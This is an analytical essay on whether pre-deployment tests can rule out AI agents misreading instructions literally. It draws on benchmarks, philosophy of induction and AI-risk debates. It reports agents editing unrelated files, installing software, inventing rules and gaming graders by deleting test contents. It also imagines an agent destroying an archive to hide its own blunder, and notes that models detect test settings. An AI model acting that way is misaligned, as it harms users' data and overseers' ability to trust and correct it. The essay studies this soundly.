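# Can any finite set of tests before deployment rule out literal misreading of instructions in new situations?

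## The question and the argument in outline

People give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a file manager, a browser or a mail account) their instructions in ordinary language, which leaves much unsaid. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56 per cent of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent can therefore do exactly what an instruction says and still miss what the user meant. Developers look for such failures by testing an agent before they release it. One bad result is enough to reveal a failure, but it is harder to determine whether a run of good results can show that none remain once the agent meets situations that no tester foresaw.

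Suppose a manager tells her firm's office agent, "Delete the files nobody has opened in a year." She wants to get rid of old drafts, duplicate slides and forgotten installers. The *intended reading* of an instruction is what its author meant, including the requirements she left unsaid. Here, it includes sparing the legal archive, which the firm has a duty to keep, and the backups, which people open only when something has gone wrong. The *literal reading* is what the words require and permit, with nothing added from context. Nobody has opened the archive or the backups in a year, so the literal reading includes deleting both. An agent that deletes them commits a *literal misinterpretation*, which means acting on the literal reading where it differs from the intended one.

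The two readings agree on most of the drive. Under either one, the agent would remove a three-year-old draft of a party invitation. The agent's behaviour shows which reading it follows only in a *discriminating case*, a situation in which two readings call for different actions. A thousand tests on folders of old drafts would therefore not show what the agent will do with the archive.

### Tests, oracles and the moment of deployment

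A *test suite* is a finite set of tests that developers run before deployment. Each test pairs a situation with a criterion for passing. For the office agent, one test might consist of a simulated drive with 400 files, the manager's sentence, and the rule that the agent passes if it deletes the clutter and leaves the archive alone.

That last ingredient causes the trouble. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, divides a test into an input, the program under test, the program's output, and a *test oracle*, whatever decides whether the output was correct. Its example is a small function that reports whether a year is a leap year and returns "false" for 1900. To score that answer, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, because 1900 is divisible by 4 but also by 100, and not by 400.

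The leap-year rule is public and complete, but for the office agent the correct answer has to come from the manager, the firm's retention policy, or a reviewer who guesses what the manager would want. None of these has to provide a full account of good behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires an oracle only to determine whether a given test should have passed on a given version of the software. A tester can therefore score the simulated archive without a theory of how every file on every drive should be handled, but such an oracle supplies answers only for the tests.

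The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deployment as making a finished system available for its intended use, whether to outside customers or within the company that developed it. By this definition, tests before deployment exclude user complaints, monitoring of the live system and repairs after release, as well as anything the developer learns by putting the agent to work on its own office files. They include tests in simulated offices and replays of requests that users made to earlier systems. Beta testing is a borderline case. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) lists recruiting beta testers among the ways to audit a system before its public release, but a beta tester who lets the agent work on her real files is already using it for its intended purpose.

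### Three senses of "rule out"

The strongest sense of ruling out misreading is *certain exclusion*, which means having evidence that is logically incompatible with any misreading. Let *S* be the set of situations the agent may meet in use and *T* the set of tested ones. For each situation *s*, let *A*(*s*) be the set of actions that the intended reading allows and *f*(*s*) what the agent does. This notation ignores the possibility that an agent acts differently on two runs of the same situation. The agent passes the tests if *f*(*s*) is in *A*(*s*) for every *s* in *T*. Certain exclusion requires that this result, together with whatever else the developers know, entail that *f*(*s*) is in *A*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*.

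Ruling out literal misreading with certainty would establish something close to what Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, calls perfection. Perfect software, an idea he takes from Bev Littlewood, never fails, however long people use it. Rushby calls software correct if it meets its stated requirements, but calling it perfect also means judging that those requirements were the right ones. An agent that deletes the legal archive is plainly not perfect, though it may be correct with respect to the manager's sentence.

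A *statistical bound* is weaker. It states that, at a given confidence, misreadings occur no more often than a given rate: for instance, with 95 per cent confidence, on fewer than one task in a thousand. Li and colleagues give a clean version. The developer picks a tolerance ε and an error level α, and keeps testing until a stopping rule is met that guarantees

P(*R* < ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where *R* is the probability that the next session produces a failure of a kind not yet seen. If the agent has a spotless record, any failure would be of a new kind, so *R* is then simply its failure rate. The guarantee has conditions. The test tasks must come from the same distribution as the tasks in use, or from one that differs from it in a known way, and the developer needs a function that marks each output as a failure or not, which is a test oracle under another name.

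A bound of this sort still allows some misreadings, and they may be concentrated in particular situations. Rushby points out that a software fault causes failure every time circumstances activate it, so the probability of failure is the probability that those circumstances arise. An agent that misreads one task in a thousand might do so at random, or it might destroy the archive every time it works for one of the rare firms that store their contracts in an unusual way.

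*Sufficient assurance*, the practical sense, is a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use. According to Rushby, such a case usually begins with claims about the losses to avoid and the risk that people will tolerate, then presents evidence and argues from it to the claims. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from the certification of aircraft software, adds the standard's test of adequacy, which is that evidence suffices when it demonstrates the claimed property under the conditions the claim covers. The same test record might therefore justify using the office agent on a folder of marketing drafts with a 90-day recycle bin but fall far short of justifying its use in the records department.

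AI companies mostly use the phrase in this practical way. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it wrote that it "could not rule out the need for" its ASL-3 Standard, a stricter set of protections against theft and dangerous misuse. It explained that the model had done clearly better on key evaluations than an earlier one. In its announcement of those protections, Anthropic also wrote of "ruling out" the need for more advanced ones. In both cases, Anthropic was judging which precautions the evidence called for, not reporting a proof or a failure rate.

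The senses are connected. Rushby shows one link, which is that a reasoned judgement that software is probably perfect gives an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose an assessor thinks a piece of software is 99 per cent likely to be perfect. Perfect software never fails, so even if imperfect software always fails, the chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is at most 1 per cent.

Much of the dispute about testing comes from confusing these senses. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that nobody can know whether a language model has learned a "misaligned" interpretation of its goals until after it misbehaves, and that safety testing can at best give an illusion of having solved the problem. His first claim is about certain exclusion. If he means the second as a verdict on what testing is worth,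 he needs a further reason to think that tests cannot support a bound or a practical case either. The same confusion can also lead people to trust testing too much, as when a vendor reports that testing "ruled out" harmful deletions, meaning that the risk looked acceptable for the trial customers, and a hospital buys the agent believing that such deletions cannot happen.

### The argument in five premises

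Programmers know the basic idea from a dictum by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, which the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses. The argument below applies that idea to the misreading of instructions and states its assumptions.

1. Every test suite is finite.
2. Use brings situations that lie outside the suite.
3. For any set of passed tests, some possible system passes them all and misreads an instruction somewhere else.
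4. Nothing else that the developers know about their system excludes the possibility that it is such a system.
5. In some new situations nobody has settled the right answer beforehand.

Therefore, passing the suite does not rule out literal misreading in new situations.

Premise 1 needs little defence, since tests take time and money and the developer has to stop at some point. It would not matter if the agent could only ever meet forty situations, because forty tests would cover them, but Premise 2 rules out that case. Li and colleagues hold that even arbitrarily long observation of a system in real use may not reveal every way it can fail, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes agents as prone to behaviours that are difficult to anticipate before deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap",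 because results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. That gap concerns performance in general, while the argument depends on the more specific idea of a *novel situation*, one that differs from every tested situation in a way that matters to how the agent should read the instruction. A drive with 401 files instead of the tested 400 is not novel in this sense, but a drive on which an indexing program opens every folder each night is, because "nobody has opened" no longer matches the access log.

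For premise 3, suppose an agent is tested on fifty simulated drives, each with its archive in a folder called "Legal", and spares every archive. An agent that follows the intended reading would do this, but so would one that follows the literal reading except for folders with "Legal" in the name. The second agent would delete the archive at a firm that files its contracts under clients' surnames. The testers can add a drive with surnames, but an agent with a longer list of exceptions could pass that test too and still follow the literal reading elsewhere. The premise requires only that such agents be possible, not that they be common. It also doesn't depend on an agent detecting tests and behaving better during them, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish test settings from real deployment more often than they did.

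All of this is equally true of a payroll program. AI systems are supposed to differ on premise 4, because engineers normally know more about their product than its test results. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of real-time systems, which engineers test under maximum load on the assumption that a system able to handle the worst case can handle easier ones. An assumption that justifies generalising from tested to untested cases is called a *test hypothesis*. There is no obvious counterpart for the office agent, since no scale of difficulty ranks a contract archive above a backup. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* also treats an AI system as a black box whose internal structure nobody can meaningfully analyse, so verification cannot prove the absence of defects as it can in traditional systems.

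Premise 5 is about the oracle. Suppose the firm has just bought a competitor, whose old customer files sit unopened on the shared drive while lawyers argue over who owns them. The manager didn't consider this case when she wrote her sentence, and if someone asked her about it, she might give one answer and the lawyers another. *Harden and Catch* calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle, because one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* traces the difficulty to language, since whether a linguistic output suits a linguistic input is open to interpretation. A tester who thought of the acquired files still couldn't write down a criterion for passing.

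If "rule out" means excluding with certainty, premises 1 to 4 are enough for the conclusion. Premise 5 extends the conclusion to the weaker senses of "rule out", because a failure rate has no definite value where nobody has decided what counts as a failure.

The replies dispute different parts of the argument. Computer scientists who prove programs correct from finitely many tests dispute premise 4, because their proofs assume a test hypothesis that limits the range of possible programs. Statisticians accept most of the premises but dispute the conclusion, offering a bound on the failure rate instead of certainty. Advocates of coverage-based testing, who list the features that situations can have and test them systematically, dispute premise 2. Advocates of staged deployment, in which a developer releases a system in steps of growing exposure, also address premise 2, because limited early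 use reveals new situations while little is at stake. Advocates of monitoring address premise 5, because a person watching the live system can decide the right answer when the case arises. Researchers who rely on formal proof or on inspection of a model's internals reject premise 4, because they claim a source of knowledge about the system other than its test results. People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions, can accept every premise and dispute only the conclusion, which they read as a claim about sufficient assurance.

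## What counts as literal misinterpretation

If a test ends with the legal archive deleted, the agent has failed, but the deletion alone does not show whether it took the instruction too literally, was clumsy, or disobeyed. An exact definition of literal misinterpretation has to refer to the requirements the agent was acting on, and Liu and colleagues provide the terms for this. The *true requirements* of a task are the conditions that the finished work has to meet. The *stated requirements* are the ones in the user's instruction, which reflects only what she knows and believes. The *inferred requirements* are the agent's working estimate of the true ones.

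Their example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The stated requirement is that the shop retries a payment after a timeout, but the true requirements include charging each order exactly once. The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that only adds the retry will charge customers twice.

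In their notation, the true requirements are a set *R* = {*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ}, where *r*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if the state *x* of the project meets requirement *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is the product

*U*(*x*) = *r*₁(*x*) · *r*₂(*x*) · … · *r*ₙ(*x*),

so a single missed requirement makes the whole outcome 0. An agent executes an instruction literally if its inferred requirements never go beyond the stated ones. It is "outcome aligned" if it reaches *U*(*x*) = 1 while the instruction is still incomplete, which it can do only by finding the missing requirements in the project itself.

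True requirements are not quite the same as the intended reading. The shop owner has never heard of the lost responses, so she cannot have had a rule about them in mind. But she did mean her customers to pay once for what they bought, and she would accept the rule as part of her request as soon as someone showed her the logs. It is reasonable to count such a requirement as part of what she intended. A change that she would reject stays outside the intended reading, however much it might improve the shop. (Sometimes she has no settled view to consult, which is a separate problem.)

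An agent commits a literal misinterpretation when it does something that the literal reading of an instruction allows but the intended reading forbids, and does so because it is following the wording. Without the second condition, any wrongful action, such as a deletion, would count if the wording happened to allow it.

### Four failures that look similar

An agent lacks skill if it would fail even with every requirement written down. Testers can usually check this by writing the requirements down and running the task again, but sometimes the extra wording itself causes the failure. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and added features of its solution, such as length and method, to the instruction as constraints. The model's own answer had met every constraint, yet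 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 85.0 per cent of the questions that combine several facts again, and a smaller model, GLM-Z1-32B, solved only 38.2 per cent of the coding problems again. The models also put more attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) on the constraints in failed runs. Although this looks like a fixation on wording, the models failed at solving the problem rather than at seeing what the user wanted. The instruction stated both the problem and the constraints, and they were compatible, so the literal and intended readings called for the same answer.

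An instruction is ambiguous when its words have two literal readings. If the manager writes "Delete the old contracts and invoices", "old" may apply to both or only to the contracts. An agent that deletes this month's invoices when she meant only old ones has chosen the wrong reading. If nothing on the drive indicates which she meant, its mistake was failing to ask her. If the invoices sit in a folder called "To pay", the agent has ignored context, as a literal-minded agent would, but her words also allowed the reading she intended.

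Knowing disobedience can lead to the same deletion as literalness. Suppose the archive contains a log of an earlier blunder by the office agent. The agent works out that the manager wants the archive kept, but deletes it anyway to get rid of the log. Her instruction provides an excuse but isn't the reason for the deletion. A second agent also works out what she wants, but deletes the archive purely because her wording covers it, like an employee who works to rule. This counts as literal misinterpretation, even though the agent understood her, because the wording determined what it did. The definition in Liu and colleagues would exclude this case because the agent's estimate of the requirements went beyond the stated ones. A tester who sees only behaviour can't distinguish this second agent from one that never thought of the archive's purpose.

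An agent exploits a scoring rule when it does what scores well instead of what the user wanted. A coding agent that recognises the grader's inputs and returns memorised answers has not followed "write a sorting function" in either the literal or the intended sense. Exploitation is harder to separate from literal misreading when the instruction is "Make the failing tests pass" and the agent deletes the tests' contents. The user has put the scoring rule into the instruction, so the agent both exploits the rule and misreads the user.

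### Why a thousand folders of clutter prove nothing

Both readings of the manager's sentence call for deleting ordinary clutter. After each test, a tester who wants to know which reading the agent follows can update her odds by multiplying them by

P(behaviour | intended reading) ÷ P(behaviour | literal reading).

For each folder of clutter, the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is 1, so even a thousand folders leave her odds unchanged. Suppose she adds one archive, and expects an agent following the intended reading to spare it 95 per cent of the time and one following the literal reading to spare it only 5 per cent of the time. If the agent spares the archive, her odds in favour of the intended reading rise by a factor of 19.

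Some situations distinguish the two readings only if the agent acts wrongly. Let *L*(*s*) be the set of actions that the literal reading allows in situation *s*, and *A*(*s*) the set that the intended reading allows. In the earlier archive example, the sets don't overlap, because one reading requires deletion and the other forbids it. But if the manager says "Put the contracts in the archive", the literal reading allows any subfolder, while the intended reading allows only the one for the right client. Both readings allow the right subfolder, so an agent that picks it hasn't shown which reading it followed.

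The point about missing cases is old in the debate about AI. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a classifier that has learned to recognise happiness from a million images. Yudkowsky argues that if none of the images is a microscopic drawing of a smiley face, nobody can assume the classifier won't count such drawings as happiness.

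Test designers can check whether their cases distinguish a literal reading from the intended one. For TiGanEval, a benchmark for missing requirements, Liu and colleagues had an AI agent write each task along with a reference solution that did exactly what the opening instruction asked. They kept a task only if this literal solution failed a set number of the true requirements. Human experts then reviewed every task.

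### What TiGanEval measured

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five true requirements, fixed in advance, and an agent can discover all of them from the code, the records of past runs or its own experiments. The opening instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39 per cent of tasks, one requirement in half of the tasks, and two in the rest. A language model plays the user, who knows only part of what the task requires and may be wrong about causes. When the agent submits its work, a hidden program checks the five requirements. If the work fails any of them, the simulated user learns of a consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The agent can submit up to four times.

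The benchmark compares three conditions. In the *literal* condition, the model is told to treat the user's requests as the complete specification and to leave other defects alone, even where fixing them would help. In the *partial* condition, the model gets the same incomplete instruction but is told to treat it as evidence, inspect the project and ask questions where necessary. In the *full* condition, the model gets the same prompt as in the partial condition, but with all the requirements spelled out, and is allowed one submission. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each of the eight frontier models met all five requirements.

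| Model | Literal, 1st submission | Partial, 1st submission | Partial, after 4 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
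| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

These models' success rate at the first submission was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The project, tools and prompt were the same in both conditions, so the models could do most of this work when the instruction specified it.

Not all of the loss was literal misinterpretation, though. Models in the partial condition were told not to take the instruction literally, which raised the share of individual requirements they met at the first submission by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points over the literal condition. But they seldom met all five. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 9.4 per cent of tasks when told to be literal and only 10.9 per cent when told to infer. Much of these models' failure came from the difficulty of inferring correctly.

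Feedback helped, but mostly with the particular thing the user had complained about. The models fixed 45 per cent of reported requirements at the next submission and another 15 per cent at the one after. They had not fixed the other 40 per cent by then, although the same model met 84 per cent of those when the full instruction stated them. A complaint describes one symptom of breaking a more general rule. In one task, the user reported that a data connection had stayed open after a response ended, but the full rule also covered responses that failed or that the caller abandoned halfway.

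Liu and colleagues also tried a *plan mode*, in which the agent must investigate the project and write a plan before editing anything. Success on the first submission stayed at 3.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna, and fell from 21.9 to 17.2 per cent for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0 to 21.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then faithfully carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

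An audit of 100 failed runs in the partial condition, drawn from these eight models and four smaller ones, makes the causes clearer. In 72 runs the agent mishandled evidence that was there to be found:

- In 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.
- In 21, it ran a check that printed the violation and never acted on the result.
- In 11, it repaired the reported instance and left the underlying rule unmet.
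- In 10, it implemented the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter.

Of the remaining runs, 4 broke something that had worked and 24 collapsed, for example by endlessly repeating the same call. The 10 runs with the mistaken belief come closest to literal misinterpretation. The 25 with a rule the agent had made up are nearly the opposite, because the agent went beyond the instruction and made a mistake.

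A prompt imposed the literal condition, so its results show how much literalness hurts performance, not how often a model is literal without such a prompt. The prompt was also strict enough to interfere with the stated requirements. In one task, a manager wanted a nightly check of server settings that ignored their order. GPT-5.6-Luna met all five requirements with full information, and after four submissions with partial information. Under the literal prompt, it met none in four attempts, not even the one about ordering, because the complete rule for comparing settings was in the project's code.

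It is uncertain how far the results extend to an office. The tasks are technical, and a program can check every requirement, which is rarely possible with a manager's wishes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user doesn't volunteer information bit by bit or half-express what she believes. The simulation was stable, though. When they regenerated 30 of its messages five times each, 96 per cent of the 150 new versions conveyed exactly what the user had observed and nothing more. They tested twelve models, none of them Claude or Gemini.

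### Do capable systems know what people mean?

Many writers have found it absurd that a highly intelligent machine would misread a plain request, and Loosemore developed this reaction into an argument. He considers a superintelligence that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, despite its programmers' protests. He argues that such a system would know its conclusions can be wrong, because its concepts are vague, its knowledge can be out of date, and it has to cut its searches short. The protests would be evidence that this conclusion was wrong. Loosemore concludes that the scenario is incoherent, because to go ahead the system would have to treat its reasoning as infallible while knowing that it was not.

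The programmers' protests show that the machine has made a mistake only if its goal is to do what they meant. If its goal is what they literally wrote, the protests show only that they wrote the wrong thing, and the machine can admit all its limitations without finding an error in its plan. As an analogy, MIRI's technical agenda notes that people who learn natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that they should stop using contraceptives. Loosemore gives good reasons not to build a machine that ignores protests, but he does not show that such a machine is impossible.

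Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues from observation instead. He says that GPT-4 generally did what he intended, not what he literally asked, and that MIRI's researchers should therefore conclude that human values are easier to specify than they had thought. Reviewing his essay a year later, he repeated that language models usually carry out instructions as users mean them and do not pursue a literal goal to its extreme, as the AIs in older thought experiments do.

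MIRI's reply, as Barnett reports it, is that the difficulty was always in making a system care about human values, which it might understand perfectly without caring about them. In a later note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his parable about a wish that goes wrong, Yudkowsky likewise denies that he ever thought superintelligences would find human values hard to understand. Barnett accepts the distinction but insists that his claim is about what GPT-4 does as well as what it understands, and he has good evidence about what it does. A request to fill a cauldron is an easy test, but it does distinguish a model that acts on the intended meaning from one that floods the room, and current models handle such cases well.

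In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had language models build toy-block structures from two speakers' instructions. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number, as in "Build a yellow stack to the right of the green one". The natural inference is that the new stack should be as high as the last. That kind of inference was always right for "Pragmatic Pia" but was right for only 4 of 12 incomplete instructions from "Literal Lisa", though whatever Lisa did state was reliable. A good listener should learn to stop making the inference with Lisa and keep making it with Pia.

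The models made the inference without being taught to. With Pia, GPT-5.1 did so in 98 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8, which supports Barnett. They also adjusted their confidence to Lisa's lower reliability. On a four-point scale, confidence in answers to incomplete instructions was lower with her than with Pia by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.1 for Claude.

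In a second version, the models could act on such doubts by asking a question. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question deducted 5. An agent that asks and then builds correctly nets 5 points. An agent that relies on the usual inference, with probability *p* of being right, can expect 20*p* − 10 points, so it should ask whenever *p* is below 0.75. Since *p* is 1 with Pia and one third with Lisa, an agent that has learned this should always ask Lisa about incomplete instructions and never ask Pia.

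None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions and built 73.1 per cent of the structures correctly. Gemini asked Pia 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12, while Claude asked them 8.5 and 9.5. Both were more accurate than GPT-5.1, at 85.6 and 89.4 per cent, but they lost points by asking questions that Pia's record had made unnecessary. Bila and colleagues conclude that the models' judgement of a speaker did not reliably guide their actions. The task is small and artificial, and the models date from 2025. Still, the result shows, in a modest and measurable form, the gap between recognising what a speaker is like and acting on it, and we need not suppose that the model has goals of its own to explain it. Asking the office agent whether the manager would want the archive kept therefore does not test whether the agent will keep it.

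### Inferring too much

An agent can also err by acting on requirements that its user never had. If the manager tells the office agent to delete unopened files, it might conclude that she wants a tidy drive, then merge her project folders and delete an outdated-looking price list that somebody opened yesterday. *SNARE* (2026), which generates tests for this problem, calls behaviour "overeager" when the agent completes a harmless request but also does things nobody authorised.

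Coding agents often do this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks and changed the working environment, such as by installing software, in up to 53 per cent of system tasks. They often still appeared to finish the job, so they would have passed a test of only the end result.

A test suite built to catch literal misreading can make agents more likely to add things the user didn't want. Every test in the suite requires the agent to go beyond the literal instruction, so an agent that always adds something has an advantage, and the pass criteria may not cover the additions. TiGanEval, for example, scores an agent on five requirements, so an unrequested change that breaks none of them doesn't affect the score. A developer who repeatedly picks the version that scores best on such a suite could end up with an agent that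 rarely misses an unstated wish but often acts on wishes the user doesn't have.

Writing the limits into a test's prompt changes what the test measures. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt declared what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overreached in 17.1 per cent of cases without the declaration and 0.0 per cent with it. The paper attributes this to agents matching their actions to the text when given explicit limits, instead of inferring where the boundaries lie. In this report's terms, the declaration made the literal and intended readings call for the same behaviour, so the scenario could no longer distinguish between them. Similarly, a tester who tells the office agent not to touch the archive learns whether it obeys a ban, which is useful, but not whether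 it would infer that limit from an instruction that leaves it unstated.

The tester has to leave the limits unstated, check the whole drive afterwards and not just the archive, and include cases in which the manager meant the instruction literally. One simulated drive might have a folder called "Legal" that holds real contracts. Another might have a "Legal" folder that holds only old pub quiz questions about famous trials, which the manager would be glad to see deleted. An agent that spares both folders passes the first test but fails the second.

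## Why finitely many passed tests fit more than one reading

Premise 3 is that for any set of passed tests, some possible system passes them all but misreads an instruction elsewhere, like the agent that spares only archives in folders called "Legal". This is easy to show. Suppose one agent always acts as intended, and a second does the same except in one untested situation, where it takes an action that the literal reading allows but the intended one forbids. Both agents pass the same tests. The dispute is about how much follows from the mere possibility of the second agent, which philosophers were debating long before office agents existed.

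### Green emeralds and sums above 57

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given some future time *t*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. The observations therefore fit "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue.

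Goodman asked why people are right to extend "green" to new cases and wrong to extend "grue", when the observations favour neither. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman showed that the definition of "green" can too. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", so to her "green" is the word with a date in its definition. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have a long record of making predictions with it. The choice then depends on the history of a language as well as on the evidence.

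Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a similar puzzle about meaning. Suppose a pupil has never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit quus, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the correct answer and 5 a mistake. Recalling a rule about counting two heaps together doesn't help her, since she may have meant something equally odd by "counting". Her disposition to say 125 doesn't help either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and a disposition can show what she will say without showing what she should say, given what she meant.

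Goodman's puzzle is about evidence, since there is a fact about the colour of the next emerald but past observations don't settle it. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which rule the pupil was following, so even complete knowledge of her past and her mind would not settle the matter. Kripke adds that appealing to simplicity cannot help, because simplicity is useful for choosing between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be right about. In the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, other people in the community count the pupil as meaning plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough.

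A developer who wants to exclude misreadings mainly faces Goodman's problem. If the agent's parameters and input are fixed and its outputs involve no randomness, there is a fact about whether it will delete the archive, even if there is none about which rule it "really" follows. Kripke's puzzle bears more on the standard of correctness, since it casts doubt on whether the manager's sentence had a meaning that covered cases she never considered. Kripke observes that whether a calculating machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, which nobody can determine by inspecting the machine. Similarly, an office agent that deletes the archive may have calculated everything correctly and failed only by the standard of what the manager meant.

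### Arvan's argument from infinitely many functions

Marcus Arvan draws on both puzzles in a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, which he summarised for Scientific American in January 2025. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A language model can meet a practically unlimited range of prompts and situations, so there is no practical limit to the number of functions (complete patterns of behaviour) that it might have learned.
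2. Researchers can observe it in only a tiny part of that range.
3. For every aligned function that fits their observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit equally well.
4. Researchers therefore cannot know that the model has learned an aligned function until it is too late.
5. Misalignment is always much more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence so far.
6. Safety testing can at best create an illusion that developers have solved the problem.

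Arvan gives the example of a misaligned function under which a model tells humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. Like "grue", the function changes at a set date. That date has passed without any model gaining such power, so a model that had learned this function would not have started lying. Arvan could choose a later date, but the example still shows that some rival functions are harmless because they differ from the aligned one only in situations that never arise. To rule out misreading with certainty, tests need to exclude only the rivals that go wrong in situations the agent may meet in use.

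Steps 1 and 2 are close enough to the truth. Strictly, a model that reads prompts of limited length can receive only finitely many different prompts. The 1.75 trillion parameters that Arvan attributes to ChatGPT also have finitely many possible settings if a computer stores each parameter in 16 bits, though the number of settings is 2 to the power of 28 trillion. Testers could try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts or settings. Step 3 strengthens premise 3 by replacing "some" with "infinitely many".

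Step 4 needs more support than the preceding steps provide if it is to cover everything developers might know. Arvan argues that research on a model's internals faces the same difficulty as testing, because it too relies on a small sample of situations. This claim concerns premise 4 and depends on what such research can establish. Arvan also warns of a different problem, that a model may learn misaligned concepts after it has passed its tests. If a developer retrains the model, the old results no longer describe it, and she has to test it again. If she leaves its parameters unchanged, the uncertainty is about what it has already learned.

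### Counting functions does not give their probabilities

The move to step 5 is a mistake, because the number of rival functions does not determine how probable they are. Suppose a developer considers one function that always behaves well and an endless list of rivals. The first rival behaves well for one year and then goes wrong, the next lasts two years, and so on. She gives the good function a probability of 1/2, and the rivals 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which together add up to the other 1/2. After *n* years without a failure, she can cross off the first *n* rivals, and the probability of the good function is

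1 ÷ (1 + 2⁻ⁿ).

After ten years, this probability is 99.9 per cent. Infinitely many alternatives still fit everything she has seen, but their combined probability is about one in a thousand.

She doesn't have to start with those numbers. But Arvan needs starting probabilities too, and the counting argument works only if every function gets the same weight. Suppose there are *n* untested situations, each with one right and one wrong action. Then 2ⁿ functions fit the tests, and only one of them is right everywhere, so equal weights make that one extremely improbable when *n* is large. Equal weights also imply that an agent has only an even chance of acting correctly in the next new situation, even if it has acted correctly in a million others. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs would do no better than chance on photographs outside its training set. Networks do much better, so the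 assumption of equal weights is false.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses this objection against a related argument about AI. A network "overfits" when it matches its training examples but goes wrong on new ones. Because an overfitted network can do almost anything on new data, there are in a sense more ways to overfit than to generalise. Counting would therefore lead us to expect overfitted networks from stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. The essay points out that people commonly expected this of models with more parameters than data points, until deep learning showed otherwise. SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible ones to have been found at random. Training does not pick functions at random,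 just as evolution does not pick proteins at random.

Counting works better when applied to parameter settings. Many settings can produce the same function, and training is more likely to find a function if a large share of the settings produce it. If simple functions have this advantage, networks should tend to generalise, at least where the world is fairly simple. SciTechDaily reports experiments consistent with this, in which researchers changed the mathematical functions that decide whether an artificial neuron fires. The altered networks still favoured simple solutions, but even slight changes to that preference made them significantly worse at generalising on simple Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or no.

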